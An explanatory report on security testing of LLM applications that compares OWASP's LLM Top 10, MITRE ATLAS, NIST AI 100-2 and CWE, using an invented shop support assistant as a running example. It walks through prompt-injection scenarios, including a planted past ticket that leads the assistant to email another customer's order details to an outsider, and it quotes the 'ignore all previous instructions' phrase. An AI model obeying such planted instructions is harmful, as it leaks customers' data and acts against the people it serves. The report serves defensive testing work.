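# Testing methodologies and vulnerability taxonomies for LLM applications

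## What risk lists, attack taxonomies and testing methods are

An LLM application combines a large language model (LLM) with instructions, data sources, tools and ordinary software. Examples include a chatbot that answers from a company's own documents and a program that reads incoming email and drafts replies. Security testers check whether an attacker could make these products leak data, act against their users or stop working. The published guidance for this work comes in several kinds that are easy to confuse, partly because one organization, OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), publishes so much of it. Some documents describe what can go wrong, while others explain how to test a particular product for those problems.

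### The parts of an LLM application

The central part of an LLM application is the model, which takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gives the simplest formal description, in which the response is f(p), where f is the model and p is the prompt. The prompt combines an instruction and some data into one text. In a translation service, the instruction is to translate and the data might be a web page. The instruction can come from the user, the application, or both.

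The system prompt contains the application's instructions to the model. The developer writes it, and the software puts it before each conversation. In a typical opening given in AI 100-2, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the developer tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should answer concisely. Users don't normally see the system prompt, but a determined user can often get the model to repeat it.

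Many applications also need facts that the model never learned in training, such as a company's current returns policy. Developers usually supply them through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a store of documents for passages related to the user's question and copies them into the prompt before the model runs. The prompt therefore changes from one question to the next, and much of it may come from people other than the developer or the user.

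A tool is a function, such as a database query, that the surrounding software can run for the model. The developer describes each tool in the prompt. When the model's output contains a tool call in the agreed format, the software runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. NIST calls software that works in this loop an "agent".

The rest of the application is conventional software, including the login page, the permission checks, the code that assembles the prompt and the code that does something with the answer. That last piece matters because it may place the model's output directly in a web page, or build a command from it, without anyone checking the output first. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, defines an AI system as an information system that has AI models among its components. This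 definition is useful to a tester because it includes the ordinary components. The guide covers only attacks specific to AI and assumes that the ordinary defences are in place, which a tester can't assume.

### The support assistant

The running example is an invented customer-support assistant for an online shop, and any figures given for it are illustrative. Customers type into a chat window on the shop's website. The system prompt instructs the model to help with orders, follow the shop's published policy and give refunds only where that policy allows them.

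Text can reach the model through four entry points:

- the chat message that the customer types;
- an uploaded file, such as a PDF receipt or a photograph of a damaged parcel;
- a help article, which the software retrieves from the shop's help centre;
- a past ticket, meaning the record of an earlier support case, which the software retrieves because it resembles the present one.

The current customer controls the message and the file. Shop staff write the help articles. Past tickets are less straightforward because earlier customers wrote much of the text in them, and the shop may know very little about those customers.

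The assistant has three tools: order lookup, refund and send email. Order lookup results also go back into the prompt, so they are another entry point. In this example they hold only fields that the shop's software fills in, such as an order number and a delivery status, so only the four routes above carry free text. In a real product, a tester would want to check that the results hold only such fields.

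### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and attributes the problem to how developers build prompts. Developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content, then treat the response as if the model had kept the two separate.

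NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The comparison is useful but limited, because a database engine treats commands and stored data differently and an LLM only predicts the next token from a run of text. Developers can use parameterised queries to ensure that a database never reads a form field as a command, but an LLM has no such distinction to enforce. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He prefers to describe the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them. On that view, the worst case for an application with tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An attacker could use the support assistant to issue refunds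 and send email in the shop's name.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might type that the refund limit is suspended today and that the assistant should approve the claim. NIST uses "jailbreak" only for direct attacks meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. Kiribuchi and colleagues observe that people often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" for the same attack. They choose "prompt injection" because it describes the mechanism, while "jailbreak" describes the result.

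Indirect prompt injection comes through content that the model reads while doing a task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion engines. Earlier discussion of prompt injection had assumed that the user was the one prompting the model. David C gives a more everyday example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

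*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as having three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The attacker controls some of the source's content and influences the agent through it, despite having no authority over the agent.

In such an attack on the support assistant, the attacker could open a ticket about a late parcel and include a paragraph asking the model to look up the current customer's order and email the details to an outside address. Staff close the ticket. Weeks later, another customer asks about a late parcel, and the software retrieves the old ticket as a similar case, which puts the attacker's paragraph in the same prompt as the customer's question. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it calls the order lookup tool and then the email tool.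 The victim has typed nothing unusual, and the retrieval and both tools have worked as the developer built them.

Injected instructions are already on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed cases from a search of 1.2 billion URLs in the Common Crawl archive, and 3,312 more found through two services that scan internet-connected machines. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, and some targeted customer-support agents. Not all were hostile, since many site owners were trying to protect their content or detect bots. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance with injections peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

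Those low rates are little reassurance to the owner of a support assistant, because the search matched known phrases and so was bound to favour crude attacks. 54 templates, most of them variants of "ignore all previous instructions", accounted for 95% of what it found. An attacker who had studied a particular shop would write a more effective attack.

### Four kinds of document

Someone who wants to know what matters most picks up a risk list, a short and usually ranked set of broad dangers. The pattern for the genre is the OWASP Top 10 for web applications, which dates from 2003 and which OWASP describes as "primarily an awareness document". Its counterpart, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, reached its 2026 edition in August. According to OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the guide gives explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations for developers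 and security teams. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, gives the entries in rank order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more power to act than is safe)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (running up the operator's computing costs)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
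9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the retrieval store)
10. Improper output handling

The order depends mostly on a vote among practitioners and less on recorded incidents. OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for agentic applications. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers the model as an actor that can call tools and carry memory between sessions. The support assistant can move money and send mail, so its owner needs to read both lists.

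An attack taxonomy is for readers who want to know what attackers do. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, arranges attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) announced a move to monthly updates, so these numbers date quickly. NIST's AI 100-2 sorts attacks first by the damage the attacker wants to do (to availability, integrity or privacy, or by enabling misuse) and then by what the attacker must control to do it. The person who planted the ticket has what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change material that the model will read at run time.

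The closest familiar web counterpart to ATLAS is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, but the match is loose because CWE classifies flaws in products, while ATLAS classifies what attackers do. CWE entry 219, for example, covers storing a file of sensitive data under the web root, the folder a web server publishes from. MITRE files that entry under "Broken Access Control" in the 2025 web Top 10, which illustrates how much narrower a weakness can be than a risk.

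Verification standards list requirements that a system must meet and that somebody can check one by one. OWASP publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) for web applications. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates version 5.0.0 to May 2025. The newer Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) follows the same design. Its version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP's sample requirement is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. OWASP recommends the second level for customer-facing systems and those that process personal data, so the shop would start there.

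A testing method is a general procedure for scoping, choosing, ordering, running, judging and reporting tests. OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide (WSTG) has long provided one for websites, and Keary's foreword to *WSTG* states the aim as a "consistent, repeatable and defined approach". For AI systems, OWASP has an AI Testing Guide. The OWASP AI Exchange's online guide also has a chapter, *AI security testing*, which takes testers through eight steps from setting objectives to retesting after repairs.

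| Kind of document | What the reader wants to know | Web security | LLM applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | What matters most? | OWASP Top 10 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications |
| Attack taxonomy | What do attackers do? | CWE (a loose match: it sorts weaknesses) | MITRE ATLAS; NIST AI 100-2 |
| Verification standard | What must be true of the system? | ASVS | AISVS |
| Testing method | How do we find out? | WSTG | OWASP AI Testing Guide; OWASP AI Exchange testing chapter |

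These three kinds of document overlap. The LLM Top 10 includes attack scenarios, NIST's taxonomy has sections on defences, and a wiki that accompanies AISVS suggests audit steps and evidence for every requirement. A document belongs to the kind whose question it covers fully. A few sample attacks in a risk list may be worth trying, but they don't make it a testing method, because a tester can't learn from them what else to try or when to stop.

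### A method is not yet a plan

A testing method applies to many systems, and a tester turns it into a test plan by applying it to one of them. This takes knowledge of the product, which is why OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to tailor their attacks. Its example of unacceptable output is a car dealership's chatbot quoting prices. The shop's support assistant often quotes prices, which is acceptable there. A tester who reused the dealership's plan for the shop would report harmless answers as failures and would probably have no test for the refund tool.

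One instruction in the same guide is to try prompt injection on every external surface. This is part of a method, and it applies equally well to a support desk or a coding assistant. In the plan for the support assistant, it becomes four tasks, one for each entry point, with named test accounts, a ticket planted by the tester, and a mailbox to receive any stolen order details. If the shop later lets customers comment on help articles, the tester can keep the method but will have to revise the plan.

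## How risk lists and attack taxonomies are built, and what they leave out

The shop's tester needs attacks for that plan, and testers usually look for them in risk lists and taxonomies. But OWASP, MITRE and NIST each sort something different, and how much a tester can use from their documents depends on how they chose and arranged the entries.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks on its LLM list by practitioners' judgement alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition appeared. For the 2026 edition, OWASP still had practitioners vote, and it compared the results with a record of real incidents.

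The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built text classifiers to sort the records into categories. About one in seven records lacked enough detail to classify, leaving 6,639.

The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders kept the vote dominant because they regard the list as a consensus product, and because one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. In their view, a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence were far apart. Four entries show how the two compared:

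| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote and incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incident count |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Full agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Clear agreement that it belonged higher |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incident count |

The published weights alone don't explain how prompt injection kept first place. It came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incident count, so the weighted average of its ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second on both, it would score 2 and top the list. OWASP probably combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals, or applied some judgement after the calculation.

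A raw count also gives a trivial leak the same weight as a ruinous one. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects what has caused harm.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the 2026 document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". By this reasoning, the count understates the risk because companies are already spending money to defend against it.

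Khodayari and colleagues measured low compliance rates, which suggests that current models don't follow most crude injections. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. Both claims can be true only if much of the successful defence lies outside the model, for instance in limits on what its tools can do.

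Strong defenses could explain why few successful attacks are recorded, but so could attacks being rare, victims keeping quiet, or databases filing the attacks under another name. To separate these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attempts failed, or to compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones. Defenses may also not be enough to explain the low count, because companies have spent years defending their software supply chains too, and public databases still list many supply-chain flaws.

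In its explanation, OWASP gives too little attention to how incidents get recorded. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that have a name, a version number and a fix. If someone tricked a shop's support assistant into emailing a customer's order to a stranger, the shop might have to report a data breach to a regulator, and it would then repair its own prompt or email tool. Other companies would have nothing to update, so there would be little reason to publish a database entry.

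A study of one such database allows a partial test. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each advisory is a public notice of a flaw in a software package and lists the affected versions, the severity and usually one or more CWE types. The researchers searched advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 that matched.

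A keyword match doesn't prove that a package has much to do with LLMs, so the researchers also read the documentation of all 133 affected packages. They judged that 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate LLMs. Another 16 were general tools often used with LLMs, such as vector databases, which store text so that software can search it by similarity. They excluded the remaining 33 as unrelated, which left 260 advisories, and randomly sampled 100 of them.

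Two of the researchers then independently gave each advisory one or more categories from the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. Their agreement before discussion was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect. The final labels were as follows:

| OWASP category (2025 edition) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
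| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Prompt injection ranked third in this sample of 100. Its exact rank means little because the sample is small and two categories had only one fewer advisory each, but it is far from dropping out of the top ten.

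Overlapping labels may be one reason for the difference. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, 10 also involved improper output handling, 10 involved excessive agency, and 7 involved both, so at least 13 had a second label. If OWASP's classifiers chose a single category for each record, they could have put most such cases in other categories, and the prompt injection count would have been low even if defences had no effect.

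CWE labels also hide prompt injection. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security for LLM applications, that CWE has an entry for this weakness, CWE-1427. But it is not among the pairings that Shifat and colleagues found four or more times, so at most 3 of their 18 prompt injection advisories carried it. The label for command injection appeared on 5, and 4 had the label for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a victim's browser. Someone searching the database by weakness type would take these for ordinary web flaws.

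The study used only advisories for open-source packages that mentioned LLMs, while OWASP's count also drew on records of AI harms. The effect of this difference is clearest for misinformation, which was near the top of OWASP's incident record but absent from the GitHub sample. People don't file a package advisory when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, but a database of AI harms is meant to collect such cases.

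Defences may well be reducing incidents, but recording practices could produce the same low count. Invicti's account of the new edition therefore goes too far in concluding from low incident counts that defences are working. The shop's tester can't infer from the count that the support assistant resists prompt injection, or that the attack is too rare to test.

### One incident, several labels

One attack can involve several dangers, so the overlapping labels in the GitHub study aren't a sign of careless annotation. The other classifications sort the same attack by different criteria.

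MITRE ATLAS usually represents a complete attack as a sequence of techniques under different tactics, so it is useful for describing how an attack unfolded and finding where a defender might have noticed it.

NIST's AI 100-2 sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and capabilities and by the stage of the system's life. The two main stages are training, when someone might tamper with the data or the model, and deployment, when the finished model is answering requests. The capabilities in the section on generative AI include control of the training data, the model, or resources that the model reads, and the ability to send the model queries. A tester can use these to decide which attackers are realistic. For example, a customer of the shop can query the assistant and write tickets but can't change the model's training data.

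CWE's entries form a hierarchy from broad classes of flaw to specific errors. For example, OS command injection (CWE-78), in which input reaches the operating system as a command, is a narrower form of command injection (CWE-77). This helps developers because a precise CWE type often indicates how to fix the flaw.

The planted ticket, which got the support assistant to email another customer's order details to an outsider, is a good case for comparing all four.

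| Classification | What it sorts | Labels for the planted ticket |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | Dangers | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and actions | Poisoning of the retrieval store; indirect prompt injection; exfiltration through an agent's tool |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Goal, capability and stage | Privacy compromise; resource control; deployment |
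| CWE | Flaws in design or code | Improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting (CWE-1427); missing authorization (CWE-862) |

Even within one scheme, the labels depend on judgement. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells LLM testing tools, OWASP's 2026 entry on data and model poisoning covers both training data and data that an application retrieves or reuses. A second tester could reasonably add that label to the planted ticket. The missing-authorization label is also debatable. It fits if the email tool should have checked whether this customer's details could go to that address, but the shop may never have written down such a rule.

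Small changes to the attack alter some labels but not others. If the ticket told the model to issue a refund instead of emailing an order, the attacker's goal in NIST's taxonomy would change from privacy to integrity, and OWASP's sensitive information disclosure would no longer apply. The two CWE types could stay the same. If the attacker typed the instructions into the chat window, query access would replace resource control, and the poisoning step would disappear from the ATLAS sequence.

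None of the labels shows that the attack came in through the stored past tickets, or that the data got out because nothing checked email addresses. A tester who wants the shop to fix the problem must report both.

### Translating between classifications

OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE. Invicti calls it the most immediately useful structural change for anyone who must fit AI risks into an existing compliance programme. Such a table helps testers look up related material, but its matches are judgements and can differ from what turns up in real software.

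Singh and colleagues made a similar table for the 2025 edition, working from the definitions of the risks and weaknesses. Comparing it with the pairings that Shifat and colleagues found in advisories shows how far apart definitions and records can be:

| OWASP risk | CWE types matched by definition | Commonest CWE types in the GitHub sample |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Functionality from an untrusted source (CWE-829); code downloaded without an integrity check (CWE-494) | OS command injection (CWE-78); missing authentication (CWE-306) |
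| Excessive agency | Missing authorization (CWE-862); missing authentication (CWE-306) | Command injection (CWE-77); OS command injection (CWE-78) |
| Data and model poisoning | Unverified data (CWE-345); faulty signature checks (CWE-347) | Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) |

Both versions are sensible. For excessive agency, Singh and colleagues name the missing checks that give a model too much power, while the advisories name the code flaw that let an attacker use that power. A tester working only from the definitions would check who may call each tool but might never try putting a shell command into a tool's arguments. For misinformation, Singh and colleagues found no matching CWE type, since a wrong answer comes from the way a model generates text rather than from a familiar coding error.

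A finding that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous because OWASP has reassigned the number. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, as Respan warns readers who have tied test suites or questionnaires to the old identifiers. OWASP also merges and splits categories. The 2023 list had a separate entry for insecure plugin design, which OWASP later divided between excessive agency and supply chain.

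For 2026, OWASP preferred to widen existing entries rather than add new ones. For example, it put attacks hidden in images or sound under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan, the project thought thin new categories would fragment the list for no benefit. That is reasonable for a document people need to remember, but it means an entry can require more testing than before even if its name hasn't changed.

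Improper output handling shows one reason that rank is a poor guide to test order. It fell from fifth place to tenth even as its scope expanded, and Patel told ReversingLabs that the entries above it had become more urgent. In the GitHub sample, 10 of the 12 advisories with this label also involved prompt injection. Prompt injection, the top entry on the list, often does its damage through improper output handling.

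### What one category can contain

Supply chain was the largest category in the GitHub sample and also the most varied. The 100 advisories contained 55 CWE types between them, and the 44 supply-chain advisories alone accounted for 37 pairings of the category with a different weakness. Six of those pairings appeared at least four times:

| Weakness paired with supply chain | Advisories | What a tester might try |
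|---|---|---|
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 9 | Put an operating-system command into a value that the package passes to a shell |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 6 | Call a sensitive function without logging in |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 5 | Supply text that the package will run as program code |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 5 | Add a second command to a value that the package builds into a command |
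| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 5 | Load a stored object that runs code when the package reconstructs it |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 4 | Put database commands into a value used in a query |

The other 31 pairings appeared no more than three times each. A tester who tried only the six common ones would cover the most frequent flaws but miss most of the category's variety.

Suppose the shop's manager asks a tester to "test supply chain". To check for missing authentication, the tester needs network access to the service and can finish in minutes. To check for unsafe deserialization, the tester has to find out which files the application loads, who can replace them, and whether a harmless test file can run code. Neither test detects the other flaw. If the report contains only the line "supply chain: passed", the manager can't tell which tests the tester ran.

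The shop could start with a version check, which takes less work. About four in five of the 295 advisories had a fix when Shifat and colleagues collected them, so the shop could compare its installed packages with the database and update the old ones. This would find only published flaws, and it wouldn't show whether an attacker could reach them through the support assistant.

The figure of 37 needs some caution, partly because some types overlap in CWE's hierarchy, as the two kinds of command injection do. The supply-chain category is also hard to define. The shop didn't write any of the packages it installs, so it would see a flaw in any of them as a supply-chain problem, while the package's maintainers would see the same flaw as an ordinary bug in their own code. Shifat and colleagues labeled each flaw by how it exposed the system. That rule is workable, but a tester inside one company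 could classify some flaws differently.

They also found no new class of coding flaw specific to LLM systems. Code injection was the most common type across all 295 advisories, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. This is good evidence that ordinary security testing still matters for LLM applications, but weaker evidence that LLMs bring no new flaws. Advisories use CWE's existing catalogue and mostly concern errors in code, and a support assistant that obeys a planted ticket may have no such error.

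### Reading an OWASP entry as a tester

OWASP's 2026 document contains much more than a list. The security testing firm Citadelo reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the document grew from 46 pages to 122. The entry on excessive agency is a fair test of it, since the support assistant can issue refunds and send email.

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. It gives three causes, which Respan illustrates with short examples. Excessive functionality means a tool can do more than the job requires, as when an extension that only needs to read a mailbox can also send mail. Excessive permissions means a tool runs under an account with more access than it needs, as when a read-only feature uses a database account that can also delete records. Excessive autonomy means the software carries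 out a high-impact action without anyone confirming it.

To address these causes, OWASP advises developers to offer fewer tools, cut what each tool can do and limit its permissions. Citadelo adds that tools should run with the rights of the person making the request, and that a human should approve high-impact actions. Respan's summary includes a stricter measure, in which a policy engine built from ordinary software with fixed rules rechecks each privileged call and its arguments just before the call runs.

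A tester can turn much of this into a design review. For the support assistant, the questions would include whether the refund tool can refund any order or only the current customer's, and whether staff must approve large refunds. The tester can answer them from the code and configuration, without sending the model any messages. A refund tool that accepts any order number is worth reporting even if the model never misuses it.

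The 2026 edition also recommends a quick check before deployment, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company. The check comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities closes the most damaging route of attack. The support assistant has all three, because it reads orders, retrieves tickets written by strangers and sends email. The shop can conclude that a serious attack is possible in principle, but not whether one would succeed against the model.

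Other entries in the 2026 edition also include details that help testers. For sensitive information disclosure, OWASP lists logs, tool-call arguments and response times among the channels that can leak data, so a tester knows to check more than the chat replies. For hidden context exposure, which covers system prompts and other text that users aren't meant to see, Invicti describes a severity scale that runs from informational to critical.

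A tester who wanted to find out whether an attacker could obtain an improper refund would still have at least six things to decide. The definition, the causes and the mitigations don't settle any of them:

| What the tester must decide | The decision for the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Entry points | Whether to place the attack in a chat message, an uploaded file, a help article, a past ticket or all four |
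| Preconditions | Whether the test customer is logged in, has a recent order and has already received a refund |
| Order | Whether to test refunds before email, and which entry point to try first |
| Number of runs | How often to repeat an attempt that fails the first time |
| Pass criterion | Whether the assistant fails when it promises an improper refund, when it calls the tool, or only when money moves |
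| Evidence | Whether to keep the chat transcript, the tool-call log, the payment record or some combination |

The entry points and preconditions are facts about the shop's product, so no general document could supply them. General rules could help with the other four, and a testing method should provide such rules. HackerDNA adds six test steps of its own to its summary of the risks, beginning with an inventory of everything that enters the prompt and then of every tool. These steps would help a tester with the first and third rows, but they don't set a number of runs or define what counts as a pass for a refund.

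The last two rows also depend on each other. The assistant might call the refund tool and then tell the customer it can't approve the claim. A tester who kept only the chat transcript would record a pass, although the payment record would show the refund.

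## Why a Top 10 list is taken for a test plan

Despite these gaps, companies often ask security firms to test an application "according to the OWASP Top 10". The practice began with websites about twenty years ago and is well documented there. The LLM list has existed only since 2023, so the web history is the best evidence of how a list comes to be used as a test plan.

### How an awareness document became a standard

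OWASP at first promoted the web Top 10 as a standard. Introducing the 2004 edition, OWASP (2004) told companies to check their existing code for the ten flaws immediately and encouraged them to join others that had adopted the list "as a minimum standard". OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) names the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Defense Information Systems Agency and the payment card industry among the early adopters. MITRE notes that companies had to address the 2004 list to comply with version 1.1 of the card industry's security standard.

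In a January 2004 email, Jeff Williams, who led the project, wrote that the FTC was citing the list as evidence of accepted trade practice in cases over SQL injection flaws. He was delighted because lawyers could follow the list and use it in court. Alun Jones, a software developer, quoted the email in *Standards for security* (Jones, 2004) and replied by asking how far this standard was a fact and how far it was a goal.

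By 2007 OWASP had changed its advice. Van der Stock, Williams and Wichers (2007), in *Top 10 2007*, called the list "first and foremost an education piece, not a standard" and asked readers not to adopt it as one without talking to OWASP first. They added that at least 300 issues affect the security of a web application. Van der Stock, the main author, says in Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You're Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020) that people adopted the list as the standard anyway. OWASP didn't entirely discourage them. In the foreword to the 2013 edition, OWASP (2013) said the goal was to raise awareness, then named the card industry's standard and the FTC among those that referred to the list.

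OWASP now rates the list for different uses and compares it with ASVS, its verification standard. These are OWASP's ratings for the 2021 edition, with similar uses grouped together:

| Use | Web Top 10 | ASVS |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Yes | No rating |
| Training | Entry level | Comprehensive |
| Coding standard, code review, peer review checklist, penetration testing, tool support | Bare minimum | Yes |
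| Design and architecture, unit testing, integration testing, supply chain | Occasionally | Yes |

In penetration testing, the owner of a system hires people to attack it. OWASP uses "bare minimum" in that row to mean that a tester who covers only the list has barely started. The label is unfortunate because an owner with a small budget could read it as the least that is acceptable and order a test that covers only the list.

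OWASP's main objection to using the Top 10 for testing is that the list documents risks, which aren't always easy to test. OWASP gives logging as an example. A penetration tester can set off an alarm in a test environment, but companies rarely watch a test environment as closely as the live site. To find out whether staff would notice a real attack, someone has to interview them and review how they handled earlier incidents.

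### Broader categories are harder to test

The web list has also become less suitable for testing. In *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a January 2026 review for the security firm NVISO, the penetration tester Dominik Holzapfel counts 12 categories added since the list began and only 7 removed. OWASP had to merge categories to stay at ten. Cross-site scripting, for example, was a separate entry for most of the list's history, until OWASP merged it into injection in 2021. Half the categories now cover more than 30 CWE types each.

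Holzapfel then goes through the 2025 categories as an outside tester would, without the source code or an administrator's account. This kind of test suits broken access control, injection and authentication failures, but doesn't cover insecure design or poor logging. Some categories are only partly testable. For example, an outsider can often spot an outdated library but normally doesn't examine how the company builds and releases its software. Holzapfel concludes that offering a test "according to the Top 10" is as ill-advised as asking for one. NVISO bases its own application assessments on ASVS.

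The LLM list has the same problem. An outside tester with a customer account can try to inject instructions through the support assistant's chat window, but can't see where the model's training data came from, which packages the shop installed, or what permissions the refund tool has. If the shop ordered a report with ten rows, the tester must ask for more access, leave some rows blank, or fill them with weak evidence.

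### Ten items look finishable

Van der Stock thinks people misuse the list because it is so approachable. It contains "only theoretically ten things", so they conclude that those ten are all they need to do. *OWASP Top 10 is overrated* (2014), a post signed "b" on the blog of the security firm Silent Signal, makes a similar complaint. It argues that readers ignored OWASP's advice not to stop at ten because checking items off is easier than thinking through the problem.

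A manager at the shop can list ten risks in a spreadsheet and mark each one complete. The actual testing involves four entry points, three tools and an unlimited number of ways to phrase an attack, so it has no obvious end.

Both writers know the field well, but neither measured how often people stop after the ten listed items or asked them why. A study might give some teams a ten-item list and others the same material as continuous text, then compare what they tested. Until someone does that, the appeal of a short list is a plausible but untested explanation.

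### Official requirements name the list

There is much firmer evidence that official bodies ask for the list by name. Australia's government security manual, a set of numbered controls that each recommend a measure, is a current example. In its September 2026 edition, one control in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) reads "The OWASP Top 10 are mitigated in the development of web applications." Another calls for developers to use ASVS, so the Directorate doesn't treat the list as enough by itself.

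Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is less strict. Its guide to items in its data security toolkit, *OWASP Top 10 vulnerabilities (9.3.1, 9.3.3, 9.3.7)*, calls the list a good starting point and separately asks for a penetration test of every web server. But it also refers to "manually checking against OWASP", which makes the list sound like a procedure. The guide tells organisations to follow only the latest official release, which it gives as the 2017 edition. The page was last edited in October 2025, four years after OWASP replaced that edition.

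The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2025) contains a June 2024 control that required developers to mitigate the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. The Directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025) withdrew it and added eleven controls for AI applications that are more specific. The notice gives no reason for the change. Instead of having to mitigate "unbounded consumption" in general, a developer now has to limit the rate of queries to the model, which a tester can check by sending too many queries.

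The September 2026 manual still recommends the LLM list as further reading, though it links to the 2025 edition. It has also added controls for agents, including a central log of every tool call. A tester of the support assistant could check that log for an improper refund.

An assessor deciding whether a company has "mitigated" ten risks will probably want some evidence for each, and a test report with ten headings is a convenient way to provide it. This link between requirement and test plan is an inference from the wording of the controls. The evidence from private business is even weaker. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a guide from the compliance vendor CyberSaint, says that security teams use the lists to document AI risk for auditors and boards. Respan's warning about questionnaires tied to old item numbers suggests that some buyers ask about the entries one by one.

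### Tools and reports use its labels

Companies that sell security tools have good reason to sort results by OWASP category, since customers already know the names. *What is OWASP Top 10?*, by the code-analysis company DeepSource, explains that scanners map their findings to the categories so that teams can see which classes of flaw they are detecting. It also says that demonstrating coverage of the Top 10 satisfies baseline security requirements. That claim is much harder to defend, since OWASP says that no tool can comprehensively test for the whole web list and discourages any claim of full coverage as "simply untrue".

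Marketing for LLM products also counts coverage this way. Trend Micro's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* advertises a set of defences that addresses nine of the ten risks in the 2025 LLM list, with more coverage in development. Nine out of ten can sound nearly complete even when much is left uncovered, because a category such as supply chain includes many different weaknesses, and a product that dealt with only one of them could still claim to address the whole category.

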